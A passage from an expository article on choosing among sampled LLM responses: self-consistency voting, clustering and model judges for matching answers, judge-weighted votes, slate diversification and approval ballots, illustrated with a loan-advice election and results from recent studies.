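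Procaccia and colleagues do suggest grouping responses, but their reason is that a group would have more comparisons than a single response. They add that some groups might be near-duplicates of one another.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency already merges responses that share a final answer. In this method, a developer asks one model the same question several times and returns its most frequent final answer. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) explains that the model writes out its reasoning each time, but only the final answers count. Two samples that reach 42 by different reasoning therefore both count as votes for 42.

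Each sample is both a candidate and a ballot, so a second wording of A adds a vote, whereas among annotators it would split the votes A already had. Suppose that of a model's ten answers to the question about the loan, five advise lending, three advise refusing and two advise offering less. If the developer groups the answers by meaning, lending wins with five votes. If the developer groups only identical texts, each answer probably gets one vote, and the tie-breaking rule picks the winner.

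The count shows which answer the model is most likely to write, and taking more samples only makes this clearer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for questions with a correct answer. Let p₁ be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer and p₂, p₃ and so on the probabilities of the wrong ones. If p₁ is the largest, the probability that the correct answer wins a vote of N samples is at least

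1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. With probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, this guarantee reaches 95% at about 2,040 samples, though fewer would be enough in practice. If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the probability that the correct answer wins falls towards zero as N grows.

The question about the loan has no correct answer, so more samples would only identify the model's usual advice, which may not be what most annotators want. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, warn that when reasonable people differ on a question, self-consistency discards minority views without any sign to the user. It therefore can't replace a jury, but its methods for matching answers could help a developer group the responses that a jury votes on.

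### Matching answers that differ in wording

Exact matching works when the final answer is short. Ahmed and Elafifi take the contents of the last box in a mathematical solution, or the last number if there is no box, and convert it to a standard form. For code, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* describes running every program on the same inputs and grouping those with the same outputs. Two different programs can give the same outputs on a few inputs by chance, so developers often generate more test cases to separate them.

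Advice has no boxed final answer or program output to compare. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) counts how many free-form answers to factual questions contain the same span of text. This suits names and dates, but it can group opposite advice together, since "lend him the money" also appears in "I wouldn't lend him the money".

A developer can also have a model do the matching. *PoTRE* (2026) uses exact matching for structured answers, but for free-form finance questions it gives a model all the candidates and prompts it to return the most common distinct answer. Universal self-consistency similarly prompts a model to pick whichever of its own samples is most consistent with the rest. Because a single call groups the answers, counts them and chooses a representative, it is hard to check whether the model counted correctly.

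Clustering groups similar responses first and counts them afterwards. A program computes an embedding for each response, starts with every response in its own group, and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until it reaches a stopping point. It then returns a central member of the largest group. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, found that this method beat choosing a response at random by up to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 on code. On news summaries, the gain was about one point of ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

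Clustering also worked better than a model judge with large numbers of samples. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the code, clustering reached 70.1% accuracy with 128 samples. Universal self-consistency peaked at 70.0% with eight and fell to 67.5% with 128.

Whole responses are harder to match than final answers. When Ontalvilla and colleagues clustered only the extracted answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was close to that of exact matching. Clustering the full solutions was less accurate because the embeddings also reflected differences in reasoning and wording. Advice to a user rarely has a final answer to extract, so matching it is more like matching full solutions.

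Ahmed and Elafifi compared mathematics with open-ended requests, using three small models released in 2024. On 200 mathematics problems, voting over 32 samples raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended requests, where a language model scored the responses from 1 to 10, the largest average gain among the three models was 0.30 points. For the model they studied most closely, the largest group contained a median of 97% of the responses to a request, so there were few distinct alternatives to choose from. All 64 replies to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the considerations they listed.

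That figure may overstate how alike the responses were. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their method groups responses that share a template but differ in substance. This matters more in an election than in self-consistency. If a program grouped lending, refusing and offering less because all three responses began with sympathy for the user, the annotators would have nothing to decide.

Neither study shows that its groups were accurate. Ontalvilla and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy on mathematics by skipping the clusters and returning the response closest to the average of all the embeddings. Ahmed and Elafifi also found almost no difference when they dropped the clustering step. A central response can be good even if the program groups the responses badly, but the result of an election that adds up votes by group depends on the boundaries between them.

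### Combining the vote with a judge's ranking

Merging doesn't help when a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested whether a language model acting as a judge could still pick the right answer in such cases. They took 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five tests and drew five pools of eight answers to each, 81,390 pools in all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers, each with a justification. In a separate call, the same model ranked the eight justifications without being told which option each one supported.

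| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 42.53% |
| Most frequent answer | 63.82% |
| Judge's first-ranked answer | 69.04% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82% to 70.95% |

The combined rules give the answer in place i a weight of (9 − i)ᵗ and add up the weights of identical answers. When t is 0, every answer counts equally, as in an ordinary vote. When t is 2, the weights from first place to last are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and the other five share one error. If the judge ranks the correct answers first, second and fourth, they win by 138 to 66. If it ranks them first, fifth and last, they lose by 123 to 81 despite including the top-ranked answer. When t is 5, first place outweighs all the others together, so the judge's top choice always wins. Accuracy was highest for t from 2 to 4 and hardly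 varied within that range.

The judge helped most when correct answers were present but scarce. When between 12.5% and 62.5% of all the answers collected for a question were correct, the judge's first choice was 7.87 points more accurate than the vote. When more than 62.5% but not all were correct, the vote was 3.22 points more accurate. The judge's advantage was 13.52 points in pools of two and had disappeared in pools of 16.

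Plain voting may have looked weaker here than it usually is. The researchers asked the model to consider a different option each time to get varied justifications, and this could have produced more wrong answers than ordinary sampling. The result also depended heavily on the model that wrote the answers. When Mimo v2.5 answered with its reasoning switched off, voting over 16 answers was right 20.28% of the time, while DeepSeek's first-ranked answer was right 57.73% of the time.

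The researchers didn't test merging free text with these pools, because they could match answers by the option chosen. It's also unclear what a judge should look for in advice about a loan. If the judge ranked the responses by the quality of their advice, a combined rule would let its ranking overturn the annotators' vote.

### Deciding what counts as the same answer

Similarity isn't transitive, which complicates grouping. Suppose the candidates include response D, which advises the user to lend half the money under a signed agreement. D resembles both A and C, but A and C don't closely resemble each other.

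*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) takes answers one at a time and puts each into the first group whose representative is similar enough. It then adds up the model's confidence in each group's answers, but the same grouping could be used to count votes. Suppose 35 annotators choose A, 40 choose B, 10 choose C and 15 choose D. D has a similarity of 0.85 to both A and C, A and C have a similarity of 0.70, and the threshold is 0.80. B isn't close to any of them. If each group keeps its first member as its representative, the winner depends on the order in which the program reads the responses. If it reads A before C and D, D joins A and their group beats B by 50 votes to 40. If it reads C before A and D, D joins C, and B wins with 40 votes to A's 35.

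| Order of reading | Groups and votes | Winning group |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, C | A and D 50, B 40, C 10 | A and D |
| C, D, A | B 40, A 35, C and D 25 | B |
| D, A, C | A, C and D 60, B 40 | A, C and D |

Ahmed and Elafifi's clustering avoids this dependence on order, but it needs a stopping point. They found that a fixed threshold that suits one request can divide the responses to another badly. Their program therefore stops at the largest jump in the distances at which successive groups joined. Their results also held up with a fixed threshold.

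This rule is meant for many samples from one model and would work poorly on a short slate. With three responses at different distances, the largest jump always falls between the first joining and the second, so the program merges the closest two even if they give different advice. On the original slate, the closest two could be A and C, which both recommend lending something, or B and C, which both advise against lending the full amount.

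| Responses merged | Votes for the groups | Winner on the votes already cast | Winner if all 100 vote again within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 45, B 40, C 15 | A | A |
| A and C | 60 to 40 | A, by 45 to 15 | C, by 55 to 45 |
| B and C | 55 to 45 | B, by 40 to 15 | C, by 60 to 40 |

Any of the three responses can win, depending on which ones the developer merges and whether the developer holds a second vote. If the developer merges B and C without a second vote, B wins even though it is the Condorcet loser.

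The developer could instead ask a model whether each pair of responses gives the same answer. Ji and colleagues similarly used a model to judge whether answers to open questions were equivalent to a reference answer. One of the researchers agreed with it in 120 of 124 clear cases, or 96.8%. But ten responses make 45 pairs. If the model were right that often on each pair and its errors were independent, it would get all 45 right only about 23% of the time. It could also give inconsistent results, such as matching D with both A and C but not matching A with C. Comparing two pieces of advice is also probably harder than comparing an answer with a reference.

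Even when two responses mean the same thing, voters may not treat them as interchangeable. Suppose A2 is gentler about the brother than A1, and three of A2's 22 supporters would rather see the user refuse than read A1. Merging credits A1 with 45 votes, but if A2 were removed, A1 would lose to B by 43 to 42. A developer could check for this by asking some of A2's supporters which response they would choose if A2 weren't available.

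### Diversifying the slate

A developer can also try to keep paraphrases off the slate in the first place. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* uses negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. It does this with a single prompt that asks a model to write four responses representing diverse values.

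The researchers tested it with 21 models on everyday requests. When a model wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. The share of sets with a response that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression rose from 30% to 53%. Another model classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels 80% to 91% of the time.

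The researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In a separate training experiment, models learned people's differing preferences better from one model's varied responses than from independent samples from 21 models.

Unlike merging, diversifying can add answers the model would otherwise have left out. If none of the model's responses include offering a smaller amount, C can't win under any voting rule. But the differences that appear still depend on the model, and even with the new prompt, 40% of the sets had no response that expressed traditional values.

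Asking for more varied responses can split the vote between different positions instead of different wordings of the same position. Suppose the slate contains A, B, C and a response that advises lending the money with interest. If ten of A's 45 supporters prefer to charge interest, A drops to 35 votes and B wins with 40. Merging wouldn't be justified here, because no two of the responses are paraphrases.

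*CommunityBench* (2026) filters candidates instead. It builds its option sets from Reddit comments, removes near-duplicates, and rejects any comment whose similarity to one already chosen is 0.8 or more. A threshold like this could remove real alternatives from a chatbot's slate, since replies that express different ideas can also score above 0.8, although scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable. Filtering also fixes the wording before anyone votes, so if the program picks A1 first, annotators never see A2, even if most would have preferred it.

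### Approval ballots

Approval voting lets supporters of lending approve both wordings, so nobody has to decide in advance which responses are the same. If every annotator approves all versions of their favourite advice and nothing else, A1 and A2 get 45 approvals each, B gets 40 and C gets 15. If lending's supporters approve only the wording they like better, the vote splits 23 to 22 again and B wins.

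The result also depends on how far down their rankings annotators approve. If everyone also approves their second choice of advice, C gets 100 approvals, A1 and A2 get 60 each, and B gets 40. We can't tell from the rankings alone where an annotator would stop.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) uses such a ballot with three model agents, which may approve any number of the proposed solutions. It also includes cumulative voting, in which each agent distributes ten points, but this method splits the vote again. If lending's 45 supporters divide their 450 points equally between the two wordings, each wording gets 225 and B wins with 400.

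Wang and colleagues derived approvals from rankings by treating the answers above a fixed place as approved. This sometimes beat ordinary self-consistency, and it gave Llama 3 8B its best result on WikiData. But a fixed number of approvals makes the count sensitive to clones. If all voters approve their top two responses, C wins the original election with 100 approvals to A's 60. When A is split into two wordings, A1 and A2, A's supporters use both approvals on them, and C loses 45 approvals. If C's 15 supporters all prefer A1 to A2, A1 wins by 60 to 55. The paraphrase changes the winning advice from offering less to lending the full amount, much as it can under the Borda count.

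People do approve several responses when they can. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts at least two responses had majority support. Some participants may have accepted the same advice twice. The researchers intended one response to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models that wrote them didn't always follow this plan.

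With three participants per prompt, a response can get only 0, 1, 2 or 3 approvals, so ties are likely and the tie-breaking rule can strongly affect which response wins. Across all prompts, participants accepted the second response 220 times and the first 212 times. Yet when the researchers picked a single winner for each prompt, the first response won 57 times and the second only 36. A rule that gives ties to the earlier response could produce this pattern, though the first response might also have won more often outright. More participants per prompt would produce fewer ties, and researchers could also ask each person which of the acceptable responses they like best.
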